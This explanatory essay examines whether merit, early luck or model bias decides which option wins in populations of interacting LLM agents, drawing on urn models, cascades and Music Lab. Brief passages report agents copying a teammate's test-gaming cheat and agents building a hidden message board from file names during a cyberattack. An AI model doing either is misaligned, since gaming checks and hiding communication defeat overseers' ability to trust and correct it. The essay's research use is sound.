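# Merit, Luck and Path Dependence in Populations of Interacting AI Agents

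## What is being asked, and what counts as merit or luck

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, set up to make choices or take actions, often with a memory, a role or tools. Companies and researchers now run these agents in groups, from a handful to many thousands. Agents in a group can often see what the others have chosen, and when they can, one answer, convention or style often crowds out the rest. The winner may be the best option. It may have got ahead by chance and stayed ahead because later agents copied it. Or the underlying model may already have been more likely to produce it before any agent saw another agent's choice.

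Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that works like Reddit, opened on 27 January 2026. Outside developers devised a scheme called MBC-20 that let agents claim digital tokens by posting a short line of code with the token's name and an amount. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) reports that agents published 371,221 posts on 9 February, and that 96% of them were token transactions. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same percentage in a separate dataset, in which token posts made up 57.2% of everything from the site's first month.

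Token posts probably won because they offered a reward. An agent with a linked crypto wallet could later claim the tokens as blockchain assets. Imitation may also have helped, but it is not clear who was imitating whom. Ayan reports that the scheme spread as human operators configured their agents to take part, and nobody can verify how far any given agent acted on its own. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 agents that had ever posted or commented, and cite a security firm's finding that roughly 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts. Moltbook also launched only once, so there is no other launch to compare it with.

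### How agents see one another's choices

The AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which 27 agents share a group chat and documents, is a fair example of how an agent works. Kozobarich describes the process in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each session begins with a prompt containing the agent's identity, its current goal, recent chat messages and its memory file. The agent reasons about what to do, takes a single action such as a click or a message, and repeats the loop. The agent therefore sees other agents' behaviour as text or images in its working context. Social influence is any effect that seeing others' choices has on one's own choice. A mundane example from the Village is one agent announcing that it is wrapping up for the day and others doing the same.

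What agents can see varies widely between set-ups. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents recommended unfamiliar songs one after another. In some groups, each agent saw a running count of recommendations beside every title, with the titles in random order. In others, agents also saw the counts, but the most recommended titles came first. Moltbook's feed can likewise rank posts by votes.

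Agents that play in pairs see much less. In the naming game, two agents at a time each propose a name for the same thing, and each learns only what its partner proposed. No agent sees how many others use each name, yet the whole group can settle on one.

Agents working together tend to see one another's choices through shared files and message boards. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), coding agents could open a file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a forum to coordinate a search for software vulnerabilities. Agents have also improvised their own channels. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) recounts that during a cyberattack on the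 AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents built a hidden message board out of file names, and some cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue.

Agents can behave alike without having influenced each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on the same model came online at the same moment to build a game, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop", most likely because they shared a leaning toward that name. Shared instructions can have the same effect. Moltbook's agents fetch and follow a checklist from the site's server every 30 minutes, and in *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) traced abrupt shifts in the whole population's behaviour to edits to such files. Even the Hugging Face case is ambiguous because, as Anderson points out, an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was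 already looking for a way to cheat.

### Path dependence, inequality and randomness

Cumulative advantage is a process in which being ahead makes further gains more likely. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (The New York Times, 2007), the sociologist Duncan Watts argued that if the history of hit songs ran again with the same competitors and the same tastes, tiny random differences at the start would grow and produce different winners. This is an example of path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of early events, so the same starting set-up can end differently.

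A lopsided result is not enough to establish path dependence. Roughly 6,000 Moltbook communities received any posts, and one of them, "general", received 63% of all posts. But Ayan describes "general" as the place where agents post by default when they are not aiming at a particular community, so it would very probably come top again if the launch were rerun.

Randomness alone does not make a process path dependent. Suppose 1,000 agents each toss a coin to choose between two options, without seeing anyone else's toss. Chance decides which option finishes ahead, but its share will almost always be within three or four percentage points of half, and an early lead does not make later agents more likely to choose it. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) calls such a process independent, because past outcomes do not affect the next one.

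Page also distinguishes outcome-dependent processes, in which the past affects what happens next, from equilibrium-dependent processes, in which it also affects the long-run distribution of outcomes. On one account that Page cites, men in early Stuart England took turns in elected office, so the next holder depended on who had already served, but over the long run each held the seat about equally often. Similarly, fads in an agent population could depend on recent choices while the long-run average does not. A claim that the winner was determined by luck requires the stronger form, equilibrium dependence.

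Page defines path dependence more strictly than most writers. In the Pólya urn, the textbook model in which every draw adds another ball of the colour drawn, the future depends on how many balls of each colour have been drawn but not on their order, so Page does not count it as path-dependent. Common usage does, but the difference matters little for the question of who wins, because early luck in the urn can still shift the odds of every later draw.

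### Three kinds of contest

Whether a winner deserved to win depends on what the options were competing at.

Songs and other matters of taste have no correct answer, so experimenters use independent appeal, which is how often agents choose an option when none of them can see the others' choices. This is a reasonable stand-in for merit in a human crowd, where it pools the tastes of many different people, but it is less reliable for agents. If every agent runs on the same model, independent appeal largely measures what that model tends to choose, which one researcher might call merit and another bias. Hashemi and colleagues gave their agents personas with different backgrounds and favourite genres, which adds variety, but the agents all still ran on one model. Distinguishing quality from a model's quirks would take an outside standard, such as the judgement of other models or of people.

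A convention is a shared choice among options that would serve equally well if everyone adopted them, like driving on the left or on the right. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates it, describing conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems. Everyone eats and sleeps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, but those regularities are not conventions because they are not arbitrary. When the options are equally good, no winner has merit, so a name that wins in a naming game must owe its success to chance or to some bias in the agents. Naming games are therefore well suited to comparing the effects of luck and bias, but they cannot test whether quality prevails.

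Norms and styles are both distinct from conventions. A norm is a pattern that group members treat as acceptable or expected. Feng and colleagues found 886 Moltbook posts that discussed the token craze in communities with no connection to it, and 305 of these were complaints, which looks like agents defending a norm. A style is a recurring form that requires no coordination. Several agents, across more than one run of Anthropic's fiction workshop, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject.

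When a task has a right answer, merit is correctness. The popular option can still be wrong, and an experimenter can score whether it is. Anthropic divided facts among groups of four agents so that the shared evidence favoured the wrong option, while facts held by individual members pointed to the right one. A majority chose the right option in about 85% of episodes in groups running Claude Mythos 5. Groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36% of episodes, although a single agent holding all the facts was right nearly every time. Independent appeal would be a poor measure of merit here, because each agent starts with misleading evidence.

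An option can also win because something rewards it. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only rule-breaking code could pass. Of the agents whose shared file contained only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying of the same cheat fell from 96% to 68%, so the label evidently accounted for part of the cheat's success. The rest may have come from showing agents code that passed. The cheat's spread was therefore not due to luck, even though the cheat was not a correct solution.

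### Why one history is not enough

An option that ends with 90% of the choices may have won on merit, because it was better all along, or by luck, because it got an early lead. More data from the same history may not settle which. In *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) compared two ways of producing a record of successes and failures. In one, each competitor has a fixed, hidden probability of success, drawn uniformly between zero and one. In the other, all competitors start equal and each success makes the next more likely, as in the urn. An older theorem, which they cite, shows that every possible sequence is equally probable under both accounts, so no statistical test on the records can tell them apart. They proved more generally that for every model based on fixed differences, there is a model based on reinforcement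 alone that generates identical data. Even records of thousands of scientists' careers have this problem, because each career runs only once.

Replaying history can separate merit from luck. Researchers run parallel worlds, which are copies of one population that start identically and do not interact. An option's fixed advantage is present in every copy, whereas a lucky start does not carry over from one copy to another. Sociologists first did this with people, in the Music Lab experiment on song downloads, and it is easier to run with agents. For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues ran 16 worlds in which agents saw recommendation counts that started from zero, plus one independent world without counts to measure each option's appeal.

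An invented example shows how to read such results. A thousand agents choose in turn between two options, Amber and Blue, and each sees the counts so far. When agents choose alone, 60% pick Amber. The experimenter runs the population four times. The table shows four possible patterns of results, with Amber's share in each replay. The last column gives the usual measure of unpredictability, which is the average gap between pairs of replays in percentage points.

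| Pattern | Replay 1 | Replay 2 | Replay 3 | Replay 4 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as choosing alone | 61% | 58% | 62% | 59% | 2 |
| Amber always wins, by more | 92% | 88% | 90% | 94% | 3 |
| The winner changes | 91% | 12% | 87% | 10% | 53 |
| Blue always wins | 8% | 11% | 6% | 9% | 3 |

If the shares stay near 60%, the visible counts made little difference. If Amber always wins by a wide margin, agents copied one another, but the copying enlarged a preference they already had. That preference counts as merit if Amber is the correct answer, and as bias if Amber and Blue are interchangeable names. If the winner changes from replay to replay, that indicates early luck, and the replays that Blue wins are cases of lock-in, a lasting majority for an option that agents choosing alone would not have preferred.

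In the row where Blue always wins, something in the set-up or the interaction must be pushing agents towards Blue, because luck would not favour it every time and independent appeal favours Amber. The cause could be a reward or a place at the top of a list. It could also be collective bias, the tendency of a population to settle on one option more often than individual bias would suggest. Individual bias is the preference a model shows before it has interacted with anyone.

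Four replays are too few to rule out luck with confidence. If a coin toss decided each one, the same option would still win all four one time in eight. With eight replays, the chance is one in 128. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran 40 replays for each pair of names. M beat Q in all 40, which rules out a fair coin. They also count F's 24 wins out of 40 against J as a collective bias, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

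The length of each replay also matters. If a run stops early, a lucky leader may still be ahead because popularity has not had time to drift back towards independent appeal, a process called self-correction. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that a longer sequence might have produced corrections they did not see.

### The three views

The early-luck view is that copying enlarges small random leads at the start until they decide the winner, so a rerun could easily produce a different one. The merit view is that early leads distort popularity for a while, but better options recover as choices accumulate and win in the end. The model-bias view is that the agents' existing biases, and the way interaction amplifies or shifts them, largely determine the winner before the first choice.

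These accounts may each fit different populations. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o settle on "Dog" or "Cat" as the name for something. The winning name varied between replays in groups of eight but was consistently "Cat" in groups of 800.

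## The mathematics of when an early lead lasts

Whether an early lead lasts depends mainly on how strongly each new choice responds to the choices before it. Starting from the Pólya urn, mathematicians and economists worked out most of the theory decades before anyone ran a population of LLM agents.

### The Pólya urn

Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. If each ball represents a choice, then each new agent copies a random earlier choice, so an option with 70% of past choices has a 70% chance of getting the next one.

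Red's share settles because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. The first draw moves it from a half to either a third or two thirds, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But where it settles is random. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*).

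In the first two draws, the chance of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third, and the chance of drawing black twice is the same. That leaves one third for one of each, so zero, one and two reds are equally likely. After any number of draws, every possible number of reds is likewise equally likely. If the first draw is red, red has a three in four chance of holding the long-run majority.

Luck matters much less when the urn starts with more balls. If it starts with 100 of each colour and the drawing rule stays the same, red's final share falls between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

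### Copying more or less than in proportion

In the urn, an option's chance of being chosen next equals its current share of choices. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) studies what happens when the two differ. In a typical version of its model, an option's chance of being chosen next is proportional to αk^β, where k is the number of agents who have already chosen it, α is its inherent attractiveness and β is the strength of the feedback. If two equally attractive options have 60 and 40 choices so far, the leader's chance of getting the next choice is 60% with β = 1, as in the urn, 69% with β = 2 and 55% with β = 1/2.

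These modest differences lead to very different long-run results. If β is above 1, then from some point on every choice goes to one option, which can be any of them. If β is below 1, the shares settle at values that do not depend on early events.

Weak feedback can still produce a lopsided result. In the Amber and Blue example, if 60% of agents pick Amber when they choose alone, Amber ends with about 69% in every replay when β = 1/2, and about 88% when β = 0.8. Copying enlarges Amber's advantage, but luck has no lasting effect on the shares.

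The economist Brian Arthur expected strong feedback in markets because many technologies improve as more people adopt them. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer who arrive in random order. One type prefers A and the other prefers B, but both get more out of a technology the more adopters it has. At first, all buyers follow their own tastes, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each purchase, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. If B gets far enough ahead, even buyers who prefer A do better by buying B. From then on, everyone buys B, so its lead keeps growing.

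Suppose A's natural customers switch to B once B is 20 adopters ahead, and B's switch to A once A is 10 ahead. By the standard formula for coin-toss gambling, A has a two-in-three chance of taking over the market, and one side takes over after an average of 200 purchases. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences could calculate those odds but could not predict which technology would win.

The winner may be the worse technology in the long run, and a small subsidy to the loser will not reverse the outcome. Neither problem arises if payoffs fall with adoption, for instance because a popular technology uses up scarce inputs. Buyers then move towards whichever technology is behind, and the market splits evenly. Even with rising payoffs, both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption eventually level off. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical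 Events* (Arthur, 1989), the later journal version, adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

In Arthur's model, adopters benefit from following the crowd because popularity makes the product better. This describes a file format or a shared name well, but a song does not improve because other people have recommended it.

### Information cascades

People may also copy one another because they treat others' choices as evidence. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed that this can lead rational people to disregard their own information, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), independently, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

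In the simplest version, an option is either good or bad, with equal probability. Each person receives a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees the choices of those who went before but not their signals. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) goes through the first few choices. Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it. If she adopts the option, Bob can infer that her signal was favourable. If his is too, he adopts. If his is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

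Suppose that Ann and Bob have both adopted and Carol's signal is unfavourable. She knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was. If p is 0.7, she should still think there is a 57% chance that the option is good, so she adopts. She would also have adopted with a favourable signal, so the next person learns nothing from her choice. That person is in the same position as Carol, and so is everyone afterwards. This is an information cascade, in which each person's best choice is the same whatever their own signal.

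Cascades start quickly, with a chance below 0.1% that none has begun after ten people, however poor the signals. The probability of ending in the correct cascade is p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)), which is about 75% for p = 0.7, so about a quarter of populations settle on the wrong choice. A majority vote among 101 people with the same signals would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time. The population has enough information to choose correctly, but most of it stays private. If people could see one another's signals as well as their choices, they would eventually settle on the right answer.

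A cascade is fragile because a thousand people in it provide no more evidence than the two who started it. If somebody published one more unfavourable signal, the person after Carol would go back to following their own signal. In Arthur's model, by contrast, each adoption makes the leader harder to overtake. Two populations could therefore have the same shares, say 99% to 1%, and respond quite differently to the same news.

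### The influence curve

Lock-in is always possible in the cascade model by construction, so the model can't show when to expect it. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) make this point in *The marginal majority effect* and use a more general tool, the influence curve f(x), which gives the probability that the next agent picks an option whose current popularity is x. The agents can differ, because f(x) is an average over whoever might come next. Researchers can estimate the curve for people or LLM agents by grouping choices according to how popular the option was at the time and counting how often agents picked it.

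After n choices, the expected change in an option's popularity is (f(x) − x) / (n + 1). Popularity therefore tends to rise where f(x) is greater than x and to fall where f(x) is less than x. This means an option's popularity can fall even while most new agents choose it. Suppose 80 of the first 100 agents chose Blue, and f(0.8) = 0.6. The next agent will probably choose Blue, but Blue's expected popularity after that choice is 80.6 out of 101, or 79.8%.

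Popularity is in equilibrium where f(x) = x, which is where the curve meets the diagonal. The equilibrium is stable if the curve crosses the diagonal from above. Popularity slightly below that point then tends to rise and popularity slightly above it tends to fall, so small disturbances die out. If the curve crosses from below, the equilibrium is unstable and small disturbances grow. For smooth curves, *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) states the condition in terms of slope, which is at most one at a stable equilibrium.

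Arthur (1994), in *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, recalls asking several probability theorists to prove where such processes end up, without success, until his office mate Yuri Ermoliev saw a way to do it. They published the proof with Yuri Kaniovski in 1983, and then found that Bruce Hill, David Lane and William Sudderth had solved the two-option case in 1980. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, present the result as an extension of the law of large numbers. Each option's popularity converges, as the proportion of heads does in a long run of coin tosses, but there may be several stable equilibria, and early chance events determine which one it approaches. The earliest events matter most. *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns* (2015) notes that when there are several stable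 equilibria, the colour of the first ball strongly affects which one the urn approaches.

An example from Pemantle shows how sensitive the outcome is to the copying rule. When each agent copies one random earlier choice, an option can end up with any share. In Pemantle's example, each agent looks at three earlier choices and follows the majority. The influence curve is then f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, so an option with 60% of past choices gets the next one with probability 65%. The equilibrium at 50% is unstable, and one option always ends up with nearly all the choices.

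Adding a little independence has the opposite effect. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) gives an example in which only 15% of people would choose the worse option if left alone, but by accident 95% of the early choosers picked it. If later choosers go halfway between their own taste and the crowd, 55% of them pick it. This lowers its popularity, which reduces the crowd's influence on the next choosers, and its popularity keeps falling towards 15%, the only point where the influence curve f(x) = 0.5x + 0.075 crosses the diagonal.

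If people instead gave the crowd a weight of 90%, the only equilibrium would still be 15%, but popularity would approach it much more slowly. At equal weights, the gap between popularity and 15% shrinks tenfold, on average, each time the number of choices grows a hundredfold. At a weight of 90%, the number of choices must grow ten-billionfold for the gap to shrink as much. An experiment with a few hundred agents could not distinguish such a slow correction from a permanent lead.

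### The condition for lock-in

Lock-in requires a lasting majority for the less appealing option, which Gelastopoulos and colleagues define as the one that agents would choose no more than half the time if both were equally popular. They prove that lock-in is possible if and only if that option's influence curve enters the region where f(x) > x > 0.5, meaning that some majority for the option leads an even larger majority of newcomers to choose it.

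To prove the theorem, suppose the curve is above the diagonal at some point to the right of 0.5. Even at 100% popularity a few agents would choose the other option, so the curve is below the diagonal at the right-hand edge. It therefore crosses the diagonal from above somewhere in between, and that crossing is a stable equilibrium which the population has some chance of reaching. If the curve is never above the diagonal to the right of 0.5, every majority for the worse option tends to shrink, so none can last. The theorem assumes that agents never become less likely to choose an option as it gets more popular, and that both options always have some chance of being chosen.

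A common model of choice, the logistic curve, shows the condition at work:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 + d)/(1 − d)) · e^(b(1 − 2x)))

Here x is the popularity of the less appealing option, d is the gap in appeal and b is the strength of social influence. Let d = 0.2, so that when Amber and Blue are equally popular, agents choose Amber 60% of the time and Blue 40%. The table shows what happens to Blue as b increases.

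| Strength of influence, b | Chance that the next agent picks Blue when Blue has 80% | Blue's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 32% |
| 2 | 69% | 13% |
| 4 | 88% | 1% or 96% |

With b = 2, a Blue lead of 80% shrinks, because only 69% of newcomers choose Blue. With b = 4, the same lead grows. The change happens just below b = 3, where the curve first touches the diagonal, at a popularity of about 79%. Up to that point, stronger copying helps the better option by lowering Blue's long-run share from 40% to 13% and then further. Beyond it, Blue can also win. When b = 4, Blue's share tends to climb towards 96% if it is above an unstable equilibrium at about 60%, and to sink towards 1% if it is below.

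The theorem establishes whether lock-in can happen but not how often, which depends heavily on the starting counts. If b = 4 and the counts start at zero, the first agent picks Blue 40% of the time. When it does, the second agent sees that Blue has 100% of the choices and picks it 97% of the time. Blue ends up dominant in nearly four replays out of ten. If the experimenter instead started the display at 50 choices each, Blue would end up dominant in far fewer than one replay in a hundred, even though the agents respond to popularity in the same way.

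### The effect of edging ahead

On a logistic curve, influence increases smoothly with popularity. But agents may respond less to the size of a lead than to which option has it. Gelastopoulos and colleagues define the marginal majority effect, M, as the jump in an option's choice probability when that option goes from just behind to just ahead. They prove that lock-in is possible whenever M exceeds d, the gap in appeal between the options.

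When the options are tied, an agent chooses the worse one with probability (1 − d)/2. Half of the jump lies on each side of the tie, so once the worse option takes a slight lead, this probability rises to (1 − d)/2 + M/2. That is more than one half exactly when M is greater than d, and the curve is then in the lock-in region immediately to the right of 0.5.

Suppose that 30% of agents pick whichever option is ahead, while the other 70% ignore the counts and choose Blue 40% of the time. Blue then gets 28% of new choices when it is behind and 58% when it is ahead, and either situation can last indefinitely. Here M is 0.3 and d is 0.14, because the agents who follow the leader would split evenly at a tie. If the remaining agents still choose Blue 40% of the time, Blue can lock in if more than one agent in six follows the leader.

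A jump at the halfway point can keep a 58% majority for the worse option stable, although such a narrow majority would not be stable on many smooth curves, including the logistic. A close final result therefore does not show that the better option is about to recover. The M > d condition is practical because a researcher needs to observe choices only near a tie, rather than at every level of popularity. It is sufficient but not necessary for lock-in, since the logistic curve with b = 4 has no jump and still allows lock-in. It nevertheless predicted lock-in well in the experiments on people that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed.

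Jumps of this kind may be more common among AI agents than among people. In a human crowd, some people might follow a trend once 20% of others have joined it and some might wait for 80%, and these differences average out into a smooth curve. The average curve jumps if many individuals share the same threshold. Agents running on one model with similar instructions might well share a threshold, but this needs to be measured.

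### What the models leave out

Most of these results concern a choice between two options. With more, an agent may respond to an option's rank as well as its share, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues point out that no general theory yet covers both kinds of influence together. Pemantle notes that with three or more options, popularity may also cycle instead of settling.

The influence curve also treats three choices out of four the same as 3,000 out of 4,000, but real agents may well find the larger number more persuasive. That would make the early stage, when luck matters most, harder to predict, though the long-run theorems still hold if the curve describes only agents who arrive late in the sequence.

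A more serious limitation is that popularity in these models affects only the next agent's choice. Van de Rijt explicitly excludes situations in which unpopular options are hard to find or the group punishes people for choosing them. A feed that puts the most popular posts at the top creates the first situation, and a community that complains about deviant posts may create the second. In Arthur's model, buyers cannot delay their choice to see which technology wins, and companies cannot cut prices to get ahead.

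The cascade model also assumes that people's private signals are independent, given the truth. Agents built on the same AI model probably share some of its mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who each looked into the matter separately.

In an urn model, each agent chooses once and its choice counts permanently, whereas agents in a naming game choose repeatedly and often remember only their last few encounters. When old choices are forgotten, a new one carries as much weight after a million rounds as after a hundred, so random fluctuations never die away. A finite population of such agents can jump from one convention to another by chance, provided each agent always has some probability of choosing either name. No majority in such a population is permanent, so lock-in describes how long a majority lasts, which may be far longer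 than any experiment.

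## The view that early luck decides

A hit song sells many times more copies than an average one. In the economic theory of superstars, small differences in quality produce large differences in success, so a hit need not be much better than its competitors. That would explain why hits are so big, but not why they are so hard to predict. If quality alone determined success, anyone who could judge quality could pick the hits in advance, yet record labels, publishers and film studios regularly fail to do so despite all their market research.

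Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, proposed that copying explains both why hits are so big and why experts can't predict them. Copying turns early leads into enormous hits, and because those leads are partly accidental, nobody can know beforehand which songs will get them. The winner looks inevitable afterwards because copying has also made people appear to agree about what is good. On this view, experts fail because the information they would need does not exist yet when they make their forecasts, not because they are incompetent.

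To compare several histories, Salganik and colleagues built a small music market of their own, called Music Lab, and ran it many times over.

### The Music Lab experiment

The market was a website offering 48 songs by 48 unknown bands. Visitors could listen to any song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it for free. The 14,341 participants were mostly American teenagers and young adults. To find unfamiliar music, the researchers drew about 200 bands at random from the paying members of a music-hosting site, removed those that toured widely or had many page views, and asked the rest for a song. Neither a college radio DJ nor the music editor of a website for teenagers recognised any of the bands or songs.

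The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine worlds. In the independent world, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, the influence worlds, they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. About 700 people entered each influence world, and about 1,400 entered the independent one. The study measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent world.

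The researchers ran this design twice, with different people. In the unranked experiment, which had 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in a grid in a different random order for each person, so no song had a systematic advantage from its position. Popularity was visible only as a number. In the ranked experiment, which had 7,192 participants, the songs appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the influence worlds. Hashemi and colleagues later tested LLM agents with the same two displays.

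### How the results varied between worlds

To measure inequality within a world, Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a statistic that economists usually apply to incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S)

Here mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs. G is zero if every song has the same share, and close to one if one song gets every download. With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, and a Gini coefficient of 0.5 means that two songs picked at random differ in share, on average, by that same 2.1 percentage points.

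Unpredictability is the average gap between pairs of worlds, as in the Amber and Blue example. For song i, with W worlds, it is

uᵢ = Σ |mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ₖ| / (W(W − 1)/2)

where mᵢ,ⱼ is song i's share in world j and the sum runs over every pair of worlds j and k. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. The overall figure, U, is the average of uᵢ over all 48 songs. Two groups of people who never saw any counts would still differ slightly by chance, so the researchers also split the independent world into random halves, 1,000 times, to see how large that difference would be.

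*Of Songs and Men* (Borghesi and Bouchaud) gives approximate values for both measures. *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009) lists the winning song's share in every world.

| What participants saw | Gini coefficient | Winning song's share | Unpredictability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counts | 0.22 | 3.6% to 4.9% | 0.45 |
| Counts, songs in random order | 0.35 | 5.4% to 9.7% | 0.8 |
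| Counts, most downloaded songs first | 0.5 | 12.8% to 19.3% | 1.3 |

A gap of 1.3 percentage points is more than half of the average song's share. The 0.45 points in the first row is about what random sampling would produce with this many downloads. In both experiments, all eight influence worlds were more unequal than the independent world.

Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, in his New York Times article. It ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality, but came first in one influence world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

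Quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, though almost anything else could happen. The best songs varied most in their share of downloads because they were the most likely to become huge hits, while songs of middling quality varied most in rank. Music Lab therefore supports a limited version of the early-luck view, in which quality limits how well or badly a song is likely to do and luck determines the result within those limits.

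The counts seem to have worked mainly by getting songs heard. The median participant listened to one song out of 48 and downloaded nothing. A later analysis by Krumme and colleagues, cited in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021), found that the counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. An unlucky song could therefore fail without most people forming an opinion of it.

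### Doubts about the size of the effect

About 36% of participants in the unranked experiment were female, compared with 74% in the ranked one, because the researchers had recruited from different parts of the same website. They did not think this mattered much, but it means the ranking may not fully explain the higher figures in the bottom row of the table. Comparisons within each experiment do not have this problem, because the researchers chose at random who saw the counts.

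The worlds were also small, with only 700 people in each. Borghesi and Bouchaud fitted a model in which each person weighs a song's general appeal, their own taste and the crowd's behaviour. In this model, outcomes in a very large population are unpredictable only if the crowd's influence exceeds a critical value, which they put at about 0.29. They estimated the influence at 0.17 in the unranked experiment and 0.30 in the ranked one. If they are right, the unranked worlds differed because they were small, and worlds of millions would have ended up nearly alike. The ranked worlds were almost exactly at the threshold, so the model can't be used to predict with any confidence how larger ranked worlds would have turned out. It also leaves out the step of listening before downloading, where most of the influence seems to have occurred.

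Salganik and colleagues believed that more participants would not have changed the results much, because both measures had levelled off by the end. But Van de Rijt later reanalysed the same data and found that popularity was drifting back towards independent appeal.

### Showing false popularity

The early leads in Music Lab arose by accident, but in a 2008 follow-up experiment Salganik and Watts created them deliberately by inverting the songs' displayed popularity. New arrivals saw low counts for popular songs and high counts for unpopular ones.

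As Epstein and colleagues summarise the results, some of the false leads became real because later participants downloaded songs they believed others had liked, but the best songs regained their popularity in the long run. Inverting the counts also weakened the link between appeal and popularity and reduced the total number of downloads, presumably because it led people to songs they did not enjoy.

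Putting the best songs at the bottom all at once was a much harsher test than ordinary bad luck, so their recovery is evidence against the view that early leads decide everything. But a song of moderate quality that falls behind may have too little appeal to win its listeners back, and the song that displaced it can keep a lead that isn't due to its quality.

### Political parties on opposite sides

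Songs are fairly trivial, and it would be more surprising if luck could decide which party supports which policy. Macy, Deri and colleagues tested this in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019) with 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant agreed or disagreed with up to 20 statements, on subjects such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had picked statements on which people had few settled opinions.

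They divided the participants among ten worlds. In eight of them, each statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that world had so far been more likely to agree with it, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if neither had. In the other two worlds, every statement was purple.

Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 29 percentage points with the cue and 10 without it. But which party took which side varied from world to world. In one world, a majority of Democrats supported a statement about student character and Republicans opposed it, while the reverse happened in four others. For 13 of the 20 statements, the more favourable party differed between worlds. When worlds were compared in pairs, the more favourable party changed in 49% of comparisons, and the majorities in both parties switched sides in 20%.

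Early participants had a great deal of influence. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to respond correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. In the worlds without cues, the correlation was only 0.18, or 0.43 according to another passage in the article. Anyone who lived in just one of these worlds could easily have attributed its party divisions to ideology, with no way to discover the mistake.

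Macy and colleagues deliberately chose a design that favoured luck. They showed participants only which party was ahead, not by how much, because they thought that in Music Lab each download of an unpopular song had raised its count and so helped to undo the early leader's advantage. Participants saw a colour instead of a count, so a lead of one percentage point looked the same as a lead of forty. This is a nearly pure case of the marginal majority effect, so one would expect lasting majorities on mathematical grounds. The researchers defend the design by arguing that in real life people usually know which party supports a policy but not the exact percentages. They found no sign that the worlds were converging, but they accept that convergence might have appeared if the experiment had continued.

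In a second version, with 2,310 people, participants could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree. They had to choose an explanation for their party's position and make this prediction before giving their own opinion. The researchers expected the prize to make earlier answers more influential, but it made them less so. In the worlds with cues, 38% of predictions went against what earlier participants had done. The results still differed between worlds, but the outcome now correlated more strongly with the results in the worlds without cues (0.69) than with the answers of the first ten people (0.42). Asking people to think even briefly about the content of an issue seems to have been enough to give its intrinsic appeal more weight than luck.

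### Giving strangers a head start

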